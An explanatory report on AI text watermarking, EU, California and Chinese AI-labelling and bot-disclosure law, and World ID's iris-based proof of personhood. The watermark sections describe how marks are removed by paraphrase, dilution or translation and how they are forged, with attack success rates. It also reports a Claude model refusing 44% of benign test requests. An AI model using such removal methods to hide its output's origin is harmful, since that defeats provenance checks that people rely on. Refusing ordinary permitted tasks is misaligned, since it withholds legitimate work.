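Dilution can hide a watermark without changing any marked words. Suppose someone adds the 200-word passage with 140 green words to 2,000 words of human writing, half of them green. The combined text has 1,140 green words out of 2,200, and z falls from 5.7 to 1.7, just as it did after the rewrite. The 40 extra green words are still there, but they no longer stand out from the random variation in a longer text. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a watermark whose detector looks for marked passages within a document. Checking many passages makes a chance match more likely, so the detector needs a stricter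 threshold for each one.

Translating a text into another language and back also weakens the watermark. Translation through Chinese weakened it most and through Japanese least, which surprised the researchers because Japanese is also very different from English. They found that poorer machine translation did more damage, even when the meaning survived.

Han and colleagues' fix, SynGuard, adds a second watermark that depends on the meaning of the preceding text as well as its exact words, so a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should keep some of the signal. SynGuard's average F1 across the attacks was 11.1% higher than SynthID-Text's. Semantic watermarks like this need an additional language model, so they take more computation, and they can make the output less varied.

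SynthID-Text did much worse in a stricter test. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) set the detector's threshold to flag only one unmarked text in a thousand. An off-the-shelf paraphraser then removed the mark from more than 90% of texts averaging about 1,000 tokens while keeping their meaning. This figure is more relevant to accusations of misconduct, because a university would need a threshold at least that strict.

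### Forging the mark

Removing a watermark produces a false negative, whereas forging one makes a detector find a company's watermark in text its model did not write. Someone could write a threat, for example, and make it appear to come from Gemini. If forgery were easy, a company could also plausibly deny that its model had written a harmful text, even when it had.

Forgers who lack the key have to learn from examples which tokens it favors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the green-list scheme has 50,000 possible contexts, and common words recur often enough for a forger to work out their lists. A scheme that uses the previous four tokens has more than 6 × 10¹⁸ contexts, most of which a forger will never see.

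Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich had forged green-list watermarks in over 80% of attempts. When they used the same attack on SynthID-Text, with 30,000 queries to learn from, only 4% succeeded. An attempt counted only if the text fooled the detector and GPT-4 judged it to be of high quality. With 90,000 queries, the success rate rose to 15%. Forgeries that fooled the detector still tended to contain statistical clues that a second program could recognise, given enough text.

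The researchers had not tailored their attack to SynthID-Text, so a determined forger might do better. They also tested the scheme on an open Llama model because they could not send thousands of similar prompts to the Gemini app. Their results point to a trade-off, since the longer context that makes the watermark hard to forge also makes it easy to remove. Google's choice of a longer context is safer for a detector that schools and courts might rely on, because forgery can create false evidence, whereas removal lets some AI text pass.

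Someone can deceive readers without forging a watermark by editing text that already has one. A watermark that survives light editing also survives the insertion of "not" or a change to one number, so a detector can find a genuine Gemini watermark in a sentence that means the opposite of what Gemini wrote.

### "Watermarks in the Sand"

Better engineering might be expected to produce a watermark that nobody can remove. Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that this is impossible under plausible conditions. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker cannot erase it without substantially lowering the quality of the text. Their proof covers attackers who know neither the key nor the method, and it rests on two assumptions:

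- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A feasible number of these changes can lead from one good response to almost any other.

Under these assumptions, a series of changes that preserve quality is a random walk through the good responses. After enough steps, the final text hardly depends on the starting text. The watermarking key influenced only the starting text, so the final text is almost unrelated to the key. A detector with a low false positive rate rarely flags text unrelated to its key, so it will nearly always miss the final text.

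The theorem matters because judging a response is often easier than writing it, so a weaker model may be enough to remove a stronger model's watermark. An attacker with an unmarked model as good as the marked one could write the text with that model instead. The theorem's first assumption becomes more plausible as AI models get better at judging text.

The second assumption is easier to doubt. In a strict rhyming poem, almost every small change may spoil the result, and the other good versions may be too different to reach in small steps. Even where a walk is feasible, it may take more effort than the text is worth. In practice, however, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues removed three existing watermarks, including the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with only a minor loss of quality.

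The proof doesn't rule out watermarks that survive particular kinds of editing. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept that strong watermarks are impossible against adaptive removal, but propose certifying a watermark before release and recalibrating its detector afterwards. The theorem also doesn't cover forgery, so a watermark that anyone can erase could still be very hard to fake.

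### Which companies mark their text

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared AI companies in November 2025 and found a text watermark at Google, none at OpenAI and no evidence of one at Anthropic. All three had adopted or announced one by late 2026, after EU rules on marking AI output took effect that August.

Google has watermarked text in the Gemini app since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including some released before the rules took effect. The watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

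OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. According to The Decoder (2024), the company said people could easily get around it, for example by having another model rewrite the text. It also worried that a watermark would be unfair to non-native speakers, who could be flagged more often if they relied more on ChatGPT to improve their English, though their unaided writing would not be flagged.

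On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that it would phase in the textGrain watermark. Eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would carry the watermark in the EU within weeks, according to Sharma (2026) in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*. Business customers elsewhere can choose whether to turn it on. An essay ChatGPT writes for a student in Canada may therefore carry no watermark.

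OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Fan reports a detection rate of about 95% for 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, and a lower rate for mathematics. The 1% target is over 300 times the theoretical false positive rate of a green-list detector with a threshold of 4. The EU's code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), so many emails and reviews are exempt.

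OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark for images in 2026 and extended it to audio on 31 July. OpenAI lets the public check images and audio for the watermark. *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the image watermark alongside Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin. The watermark can remain after a screenshot, which would strip the signed record. SynthID for images is a different technique from SynthID-Text.

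About 190 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, had signed the EU's code by August, according to Nemecek and colleagues. Signing commits a company to the code but does not show that its text already carries a mark.

### Checking a watermark from outside

Most people cannot check a text for these watermarks. Anthropic offers its detector to some businesses and to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational institutions. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and professional bodies, and as of late 2025 Google offered its detector only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers. A student whose essay is flagged by a university may therefore be unable to repeat the test.

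Without the key, even confirming that a model uses a watermark is difficult. Jovanović and colleagues reliably detected SynthID-Text on a model they had watermarked themselves. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied the same kind of test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, and detected no watermark in any of ten configurations. One possible reason is that the watermark skips context it has already used, and counts text in the prompt as used. A test that asks the model to copy that text would then measure only unmarked choices.

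Desyatirikov's redesigned test had Claude write out a long number and then choose one of four fruits. If a watermark were present, the number's last digit should push the choice in a consistent direction. Fable 5.1 showed a strong effect, and two Claude models without watermarks at the time did not. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

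By November, Anthropic also listed the two comparison models as watermarked. Sonnet 5 now showed nearly the same pattern as Fable and refused no requests, but Haiku 4.5 still showed no pattern. An open model without a watermark had also produced an effect as large as Fable's. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's pattern, and the change in Sonnet 5 is good evidence for that, though only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

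Privacy is even harder to check. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information that identifies a user, and the published SynthID-Text method doesn't add any either. But a company could give each customer a different key, then trace a text to a customer by finding the key that matched. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could distinguish separate keys from a single shared one. They recommend independent audits, which would let a company show that its privacy claims were true.

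### Text with and without a mark

A detected watermark suggests only that a particular company's model processed the text. If Claude translates an essay that a person wrote in Polish, Claude chooses every English word, so the whole translation carries the watermark. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A university that allows translation but forbids ghostwriting cannot use the watermark to tell the two apart.

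Each detector also finds only watermarks made with its own company's key. Someone who doesn't know which model might have written a text has to run every detector, and each one adds to the chance of a false positive. Three independent detectors with a 1% false positive rate would together flag about 3% of unmarked texts.

A watermark detector can't identify AI text from companies that don't use watermarks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a larger gap. The watermark is usually part of the software that chooses words, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Chenchen Gu and colleagues trained open models to produce a watermark without that software, but found that further training on ordinary text could remove the watermark.

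A missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote a text. Suppose AI wrote half of a batch of essays, 60% of the AI essays came from models that add watermarks, and detectors find 80% of those watermarks and wrongly flag 1% of the human essays. AI would still have written about 34% of the unflagged essays, compared with 50% of the whole batch, so a clean result is weak evidence of a human author. It is weaker still if the people most intent on hiding their use of AI choose a model without watermarks or paraphrase its output.

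## Legal duties to label AI output and disclose bots

AI companies used to choose whether to watermark their text, but Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now makes marking compulsory. It also requires AI companies to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and some users of AI to label what they publish. California and China have laws with similar aims, but they cover different media and apply to different people.

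### The duties and their dates

Article 50 distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. For example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that uses it to write articles is a deployer.

| Duty | Who has to comply | Main exceptions | Applies from |
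|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | Cases where it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark output so that software can recognise it | Providers | Standard editing and other minor changes | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | A less intrusive notice is enough for evident art, satire or fiction | 2 August 2026 |
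| Disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

Each duty also exempts systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. A further duty is to tell people when a system is inferring their emotions or sorting them by biometric data, but this has little to do with recognising machines.

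All of these duties applied by December 2026. Some confusion about the dates comes from the "digital omnibus", an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's summary, the omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, from August 2026 to December 2027. It barely changed Article 50. Its one concession there was to give providers of systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output.

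The maximum fine for breaking any of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT.

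### When an AI system has to identify itself

People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system by their first interaction with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Under the guidelines, a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling a chatbot an "assistant". Obvious cases are exempt, but only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot on a public website does not.

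An AI agent that deals with a person must disclose that it is artificial and also on whose behalf it is acting. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table, for example, would have to say that it is an AI system and name the diner. Naming the diner does not by itself settle who is liable for what the agent does. If the provider cannot predict when an agent will deal with people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter them.

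This duty protects people rather than websites, so an agent that browses a shop, fills a basket and pays probably doesn't have to identify itself under Article 50 if it exchanges data only with the shop's server. That holds even if it presents itself as an ordinary browser, as the traffic on the telecom carrier's sites did. The duty would apply if the agent opened a chat with one of the shop's staff. Online surveys are a harder case because a researcher reads the answers, but usually much later, and the guidelines describe direct interaction as typically happening in real time or close to it.

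The European Commission also does not require disclosure under this rule when a person properly reviews an AI system's reply and sends it as the main participant in the conversation. The Zurich researchers reviewed their AI-written comments before posting them on r/changemyview. A similar experiment in the EU might therefore comply with this part of Article 50, even if its invented identities deceived people.

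### Marking text under the code of practice

The marking duty covers text, images, audio and video, but not source code or very short outputs. Grammar correction and translation are exempt as minor changes, but summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. EU law would therefore not require a watermark on Claude's translation of an essay that a person wrote in Polish, although Claude's method adds one.

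The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, sets out practical measures for meeting the duty. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that its marks are adequate, and may face more requests for information. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections, according to the Commission, but only 103 had signed the section on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

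Signatories have to mark images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF with both digitally signed metadata, which is stored in the file alongside the content, and an imperceptible watermark. If someone copies a paragraph out of a PDF, the metadata is lost and only the watermark can identify it as AI output. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. The code exempts text under 200 tokens because current methods cannot mark it with even basic reliability.

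Signatories also have to offer a detector, normally free of charge. For watermarks in free-form text, they may let only verified experts use it, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational institutions, because the results can be misleading. The code permits this restriction only until more reliable detectors become established.

The code sets no minimum detection rate. Signatories must make their marks withstand paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and deliberate attacks, but only as far as technically feasible. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can rely on their own tests, which the authorities may review. So it is unclear whether OpenAI's text watermark, which fades quickly as synonyms replace the original words, is robust enough to comply.

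Detectors that work without a mark are optional under the code, whose drafters considered them too immature to meet the Act's requirements. That judgement looks harsh for plain AI text but fair for text put through a humanizer.

Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. One option is a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that points to the right detector, so that a teacher would not have to run every company's detector on an essay.

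### Labels on published text and deepfakes

Readers and viewers must be able to notice a deployer's disclosure without special tools, so a provider's hidden mark does not satisfy the deployer's duty. The AI Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Text has a separate rule. The code provides free icons that combine the letters "AI" with "generated" or "modified", which publishers can place near a headline.

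The rule for text covers subjects such as politics, public health and the economy, but not fantasy novels or private correspondence. A newspaper can also omit the label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of an article, including its facts, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check does not count as a review. An unlabelled news article may therefore be entirely AI-written, so the label is more useful for identifying unreviewed text than for telling whether a person or an AI wrote it.

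Article 50 does not require people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes to label its output. The European Commission gives the examples of students writing homework with AI and individuals sharing deepfakes on social media. Other laws and school rules still apply to them, and the provider still has to mark the output. But a university that suspects an essay was written with AI has to rely on the provider's watermark, since the student had no legal duty to label it.

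### California and China

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019, before chatbots could hold convincing conversations. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law covers accounts that are entirely or almost entirely automated and communicate in any medium.

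California's SB 1001 binds whoever uses the bot, whereas Article 50 of the EU's AI Act binds the company that supplies the system. SB 1001 also depends on intent, unlike Article 50. A bot that befriended lonely people without selling anything or mentioning an election would fall outside the California law, but in the EU its provider would have to make it identify itself as AI.

The California AI Transparency Act, SB 942, regulates AI output rather than conversations. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't help a teacher check a suspicious essay or a site detect fake written reviews. Companies whose publicly available generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users must place hidden information in the output, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A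 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the law's start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. It also added duties for large platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require two kinds of label:

- A visible label, which for text can be a notice or symbol at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between.
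- A hidden label in the file's metadata, which records that the content is AI-generated, which company's service produced it and a reference number.

The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so text copied out of a file can lose its hidden label.

Unlike Article 50, the Chinese rules require platforms to look for AI content. A platform must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content AI-generated, it must tell readers that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Users must declare AI content they post, with no exception for personal use.

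This closes some of the gaps in the EU's approach, but it also brings back false positives. A platform that searches text for traces of AI faces the same difficulties as any AI-text detector, and could publicly label a person's writing as suspected AI output.

### Labels and people who mean to deceive

The European Commission's overview, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, justifies the duties on the grounds that AI is increasingly hard to tell from people. It argues that people who know they are dealing with AI can decide how far to rely on it, which should reduce fraud, impersonation and manipulation. Jones and Bergen's conversation experiments support the premise that people struggle to tell AI from humans, so a chatbot that identifies itself gives them information they could not reliably get by questioning it.

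The case for requiring labels is weaker for deliberate deception, because someone running a fraud has no reason to add a label. Suppose AI writes 1,000 of the 10,000 posts on a forum. Honest users post 800 of these with labels, and deceivers post the other 200 without them. The labels reduce the AI share of unlabelled posts from 10% to about 2%, but all the remaining AI posts come from deceivers. If readers start to trust unlabelled posts more, the deceivers benefit.

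WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, made a similar objection to the second draft of the EU code, writing that motivated disinformation actors "face zero friction". It proposed that developers of base models build in marking during training, and that platforms hosting models for download preserve it. The final code only encourages developers to build watermarks into their models. Making this compulsory would stop people from getting unmarked text by running a downloaded model unchanged, but they could still remove the watermark with further training.

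Disclosure rules are more useful for assigning blame afterwards. Under such a rule, an authority needs to show only that an AI system was involved, that the required disclosure was missing and that no exception applied, whereas it might otherwise have to prove that a message was false or caused harm. Proving that AI was involved can still be difficult if the text has no watermark, and may require records from the AI company or from whoever ran the account.

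Providers are much easier to check than anonymous deployers. An official can open a provider's chatbot, see whether it identifies itself as AI, and then run the provider's own detector on its replies. Enforcement will therefore probably work best against established companies, which have the least reason to hide their use of AI.

There is little enforcement to judge these laws by so far. The Commission's published guidance on Article 50 describes the possible fines but reports none, and the marking duty began to apply to older systems only in December 2026. SB 1001 has been in force longer, but it produced no prominent case in its first six years. Possible reasons are that the law requires proof of intent and that it is hard to find out who runs a bot. China's internet regulator made missing labels one target of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, which began before the labelling measures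 took effect.

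## World ID and proof of personhood

Someone who runs forty accounts by hand can pass every CAPTCHA, and labels for AI output don't apply to what they write. To stop this, a site needs proof of personhood, which limits each person to one account. World ID, the best-known project of this kind, scans people's irises and then gives them a digital credential. Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, launched it in 2023 under the name Worldcoin. One of the company's founders, Sam Altman, also runs OpenAI. Torpey (2026) points out in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that one of Altman's companies makes realistic fakes easier to produce while the other sells protection against them.

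### Why uniqueness is harder to prove than humanity

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur showed that a network can rule out these attacks only if a central authority vouches for identities, except under unrealistic conditions, such as all participants having about the same computing power.

A site can test whether a visitor is human without keeping a record of them, but to test whether the visitor is new, it has to compare them with everyone it has already admitted. For that it needs a record of something that every person has, that stays the same for years and that nobody can easily get more of. Phone numbers and payment cards partly meet this description, though many people have two phone numbers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that they work because someone checked the holder's identity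 before issuing them, and that such checks are hard to scale.

Reputation is a poor substitute for such a record, because fake accounts can vouch for one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) measured this in ERC-8004, a system for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. On one blockchain, the study flagged 92.6% of the ratings with purported proof of payment as part of Sybil attacks. The share was almost the same for ratings with no evidence of a transaction. The flags are estimates, but a customer choosing an agent would learn very little from those ratings.

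AI agents have no irises to scan, and an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that the methods for showing that people are unique do not work for agents. To limit the number of agents, a system therefore has to count the people or companies behind them.

### From an iris to a one-time number

World ID enrols a person in five steps:

1. The Orb, a spherical camera, photographs the person's face and irises and checks that a living person is present.
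2. Software turns each iris image into an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros. It also makes a mask that marks the unreliable bits, for example where an eyelash covered the eye.
3. The Orb splits the codes into parts and sends the parts to separate organisations, which jointly compare them with every code already enrolled.
4. If nothing matches, World adds a number called an identity commitment to a public list. The person's phone keeps the secret from which it calculated that number.
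5. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows that its secret belongs to some entry on the list, without revealing which.

Two photographs of the same eye never give exactly the same code, so the comparison in step 3 has to allow for small differences. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system does this. Two of the five researchers worked for the Worldcoin Foundation. The software ignores the masked bits and calculates the fraction of the remaining bits that differ between the two codes. If that fraction is below a threshold, it treats the codes as coming from the same eye.

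Suppose 9,600 bits remain after masking and the threshold is 0.35. Two images of the same eye might differ in 1,500 bits, a fraction of 0.16, so they match. Codes from different eyes differ in roughly half their bits, so they might differ in 4,700, a fraction of 0.49, which is well above the threshold. Because people tilt their heads, the software repeats the comparison with the new code rotated by 31 different small amounts. It does this for both eyes.

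To do the same calculation on split codes, the software first replaces each 0 with 1, each 1 with −1 and each masked bit with 0. It then multiplies the two codes position by position and adds up the results. Every bit on which the codes agree adds 1 and every bit on which they differ subtracts 1, so the codes match if

sum > (1 − 2R) × M

where R is the threshold and M is the number of bits compared. In the example, the right-hand side is 2,880. The sum is 6,600 for the same eye and 200 for different eyes.

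The organisations can calculate this sum without seeing either code. In a simplified version of the method, the Orb hides a value s by choosing a random number r and sending s + r, s + 2r and s + 3r to three organisations. If s is 1 and r is 500, they receive 501, 1,001 and 1,501. No organisation can work out s from its number alone, but each can use the numbers it receives to calculate part of the answer. They have to combine their parts only for the final yes or no.

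Any two of the three could combine their parts to recover the code (2 × 501 − 1,001 = 1), so the method assumes that at most one is dishonest. The basic version also assumes that all three follow the procedure, even if they are curious about the data. World moved its iris codes to a split system in May 2024 and deleted the old database, Biometric Update reported at the time. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that in a later version, the comparison is run by the engineering company Nethermind and three universities, in Erlangen-Nuremberg, South Korea and Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any part of it. Users still have to trust the Orb, which captures the whole image before splitting the code.

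The proof in step 5 is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Worldcoin's documentation compares it to proving that you are over 18 without giving your date of birth. If the phone proved only that someone was on the list, that person could open as many accounts as they liked. The phone therefore also sends a nullifier, which World ID's code documentation defines as a one-time identifier derived from the user, the service and the action.

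If someone tries to open a second account on a forum, their phone produces the same nullifier as before and the forum refuses the account. They can't invent a new nullifier, because the proof must show that the nullifier comes from a secret on the list. A dating site receives a different nullifier from the same person, so the two sites can't use nullifiers to link the accounts, though they can still link them if the person gives both sites the same email address.

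### How errors grow with enrolment

Each newcomer has to differ from everyone already enrolled, so the chance of a mistake grows with the system. If a comparison between two people produces a false match with probability f, and N people are enrolled, the system wrongly refuses a newcomer with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f were one in a billion, for example, the chance of wrongly refusing a new person would be 1.8% with 18 million people enrolled and 63% with a billion. About 162,000 people would have been wrongly refused by the time 18 million had enrolled. To keep wrong refusals at 1% with a billion people enrolled, f would have to be about one in 100 billion.

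Iris recognition may be accurate enough to tell a newcomer from everyone already enrolled. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005) compared 632,500 images from a border programme in the Middle East with one another and reported a false match rate below one in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. At a rate of one in 200 billion, a system with a billion people enrolled would wrongly refuse 0.5% of newcomers.

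But a strict threshold makes the system miss more true matches, which would let some people enrol twice. An independent test by NIST, the US standards institute, measured both errors together in 2018. With 160,000 people enrolled, the best program wrongly matched one in 1,000 newcomers and failed to recognise one in 150 people already enrolled. The first figure implies an f of about one in 160 million. At that setting, a system with 18 million people would wrongly refuse about 11% of newcomers, and one with a billion would refuse nearly all. To avoid this, World would have to use a stricter threshold, better images or better software.

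Using both eyes can reduce either wrongful refusals or repeat enrolments, depending on how the system combines the results. Suppose each eye produces a false match once in a million comparisons and the two eyes' errors are independent. If the system refuses a newcomer only when both eyes match the same person, the false match rate is one in a trillion, and 0.1% of newcomers are wrongly refused once a billion people are enrolled. If one matching eye is enough for refusal, almost every newcomer is refused. But if the software fails to match a returning eye 1% of the time, 2% of repeat visitors can enrol again under the first rule, compared with 0.01% under the second.

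People the system wrongly rejects may also find it hard to appeal. Bloemen and colleagues describe a way to reveal that an enrolled code matched, but not which one. This protects the privacy of the person whose code matched, but it also means nobody can compare the two records and see that they belong to different people.

The work of comparing codes also grows as more people enroll. With 18 million people enrolled, each newcomer requires about 1.1 billion code comparisons, counting both eyes and all 31 rotations. Bloemen and colleagues reached 4.29 billion a second, or about 69 million comparisons between people, using eight high-end graphics processors for each of the three parties. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) gives up to 50 million a second for the deployed system, which is similar if that figure also counts people. At the higher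 speed, checking one newcomer today takes about a quarter of a second. But enrolling a billion people would take a single installation about 230 years, so World would need many more machines or a way to search without comparing every pair.

### Credentials that someone else uses

Even a perfect iris comparison would show only that one person obtained one credential, and someone else may use it. In May 2023, before the official launch, CoinDesk reported a black market in China for World IDs from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, sold for as little as $30. Worldcoin acknowledged that some people had been paid to enrol while the credential went to another person's app.

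Even a credential that people can buy makes Sybil attacks more expensive. If Reddit required one for each account, that would stop most spam. At $30 per credential, a thousand accounts would cost $30,000 instead of about $90, and the buyer would have to find a thousand people willing to sell.

World's main countermeasure against the sale of World IDs is Face Auth, first piloted in September 2024. It compares a live selfie with a signed copy of the Orb's picture, which is stored on the user's phone. A buyer would need the seller's face each time a service asked for the check. This makes a one-off sale less useful, but the seller can still rent out the credential and take a selfie whenever the buyer needs one, much as human workers solve CAPTCHAs for solver services. More frequent checks would make renting more expensive but would also interrupt honest users more often.

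A system can also make stolen or sold credentials less valuable by letting people return to an Orb, cancel the old credential and get a new one. A buyer then can't be sure that the seller won't cancel the credential the next day. Someone whose employer, partner or government has taken control of their credential could replace it in the same way, if they can reach an Orb safely and keep the new credential hidden.

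A selfie check does not show who is typing afterwards. A World ID holder can pass it and then have a chatbot write every post, or use World's AgentKit to delegate the credential to an AI agent.

### People without an Orb and a system with one issuer

To enrol, people have to visit an Orb in person, which excludes those who live far from one or can't travel. Some eye conditions prevent a usable scan, and some people do not want a company to photograph their eyes. These people lose little if a site offers World ID as one option among others, but a site that requires it for an account shuts them out along with the bots.

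Being locked out is also worse than failing a CAPTCHA. A user's nullifier stays the same, so a site can ban them permanently. This is useful against spammers, but someone banned by mistake cannot start again with a new account.

World ID also depends on one family of hardware. Each Orb holds keys that let the system recognise its scans as genuine. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) that a malicious or hacked manufacturer could use a hidden flaw to create any number of fake identities. Nobody could spot them in the public list, because their commitments would look like any others. Independent inspectors can check a sample of Orbs and publish the software, but they could miss a few altered devices.

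In 2023 TechCrunch reported that hackers had used password-stealing malware to get into the accounts of several people who run Orbs. Worldcoin said the hackers had not accessed any user's personal data. Breaking a single credential gains an attacker more as more services rely on it. An analysis by INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, warned that the platform could become a critical vulnerability in the hands of adversaries.

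### What regulators found

Most regulators have objected to how World obtained consent and what data it kept. In 2022, MIT Technology Review described recruiters in poorer countries offering cash and gifts to people who did not understand what they were agreeing to. After the launch, World gave new members in many countries its own cryptocurrency, WLD.

Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that World had obtained consent through inducement, and ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The deletion was confirmed in January 2026. Torpey reports that the Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, calling the tokens "undue influence" that made consent invalid. In November 2025, Thailand's authorities ordered World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and suspend its operations, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties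 with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had gone further in May 2024, finding the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" and ordering World to stop. The commissioner reasoned that World did not need face images because staff at each site could see that visitors were human. That is a good argument against collecting face images, but the iris scan is meant to detect whether a visitor has already enrolled, and staff could not have known if someone had done so in another city. The commissioner also objected to World keeping data for up to ten years to train its software.

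In the EU, the main case is in Bavaria, where Tools for Humanity has its European subsidiary. In December 2024 the state's data protection authority ordered World to set up a deletion procedure that complied with EU law, get explicit consent for some of its processing, and erase certain older records. World appealed, arguing that its split iris codes are anonymous, which would put them outside EU data protection law.

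That argument is hard to sustain because the system exists to recognise people who come back. None of the organisations can read an iris code alone, but together they can tell that the person in front of an Orb is already enrolled. World can reply that this check reveals neither a name nor a code. Whether being recognisable matters more than keeping the name and code hidden is a legal question, and a court that agreed with World would also be deciding that people have no right to have their iris codes deleted.

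If World deletes someone's iris code but leaves their credential active, that person can enrol again and hold two credentials. World therefore has to cancel the old credential too, but it cannot find it from the iris code alone if it has kept codes and credentials properly separate.

Spain blocked World's scanning in March 2024, and its data protection agency issued a further warning in February 2026. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, said in October 2026 that people do not have to hand their photos to Altman or anyone at World, and cited the project's open-source code. Publishing the code helps with concerns about data handling if the Orbs actually run it, but does not address the finding that people agreed to be scanned because they needed the money.

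### Enrolment and use in late 2026

World had about 10 million verified members in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*, and about 17.9 million in April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). It gained an average of about half a million members a month over that period. The company's original goal was a billion members, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). At the same pace, reaching that goal would take about another 150 years.

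In February 2026, Biometric Update reported that World's app had nearly 40 million users, but that the Orb had verified just over 17 million people. The difference matters because each company that accepts World ID chooses the level of verification it requires. A site that accepts a weaker level gets weaker evidence that each account belongs to a different person, even though its users see the same brand.

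The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* describes the company's growth strategy moving from token rewards towards paid verification for businesses, consumer apps and AI agents. By October 2026 the token had fallen about 95% from its peak, so it was a weaker reason to enrol anyway.

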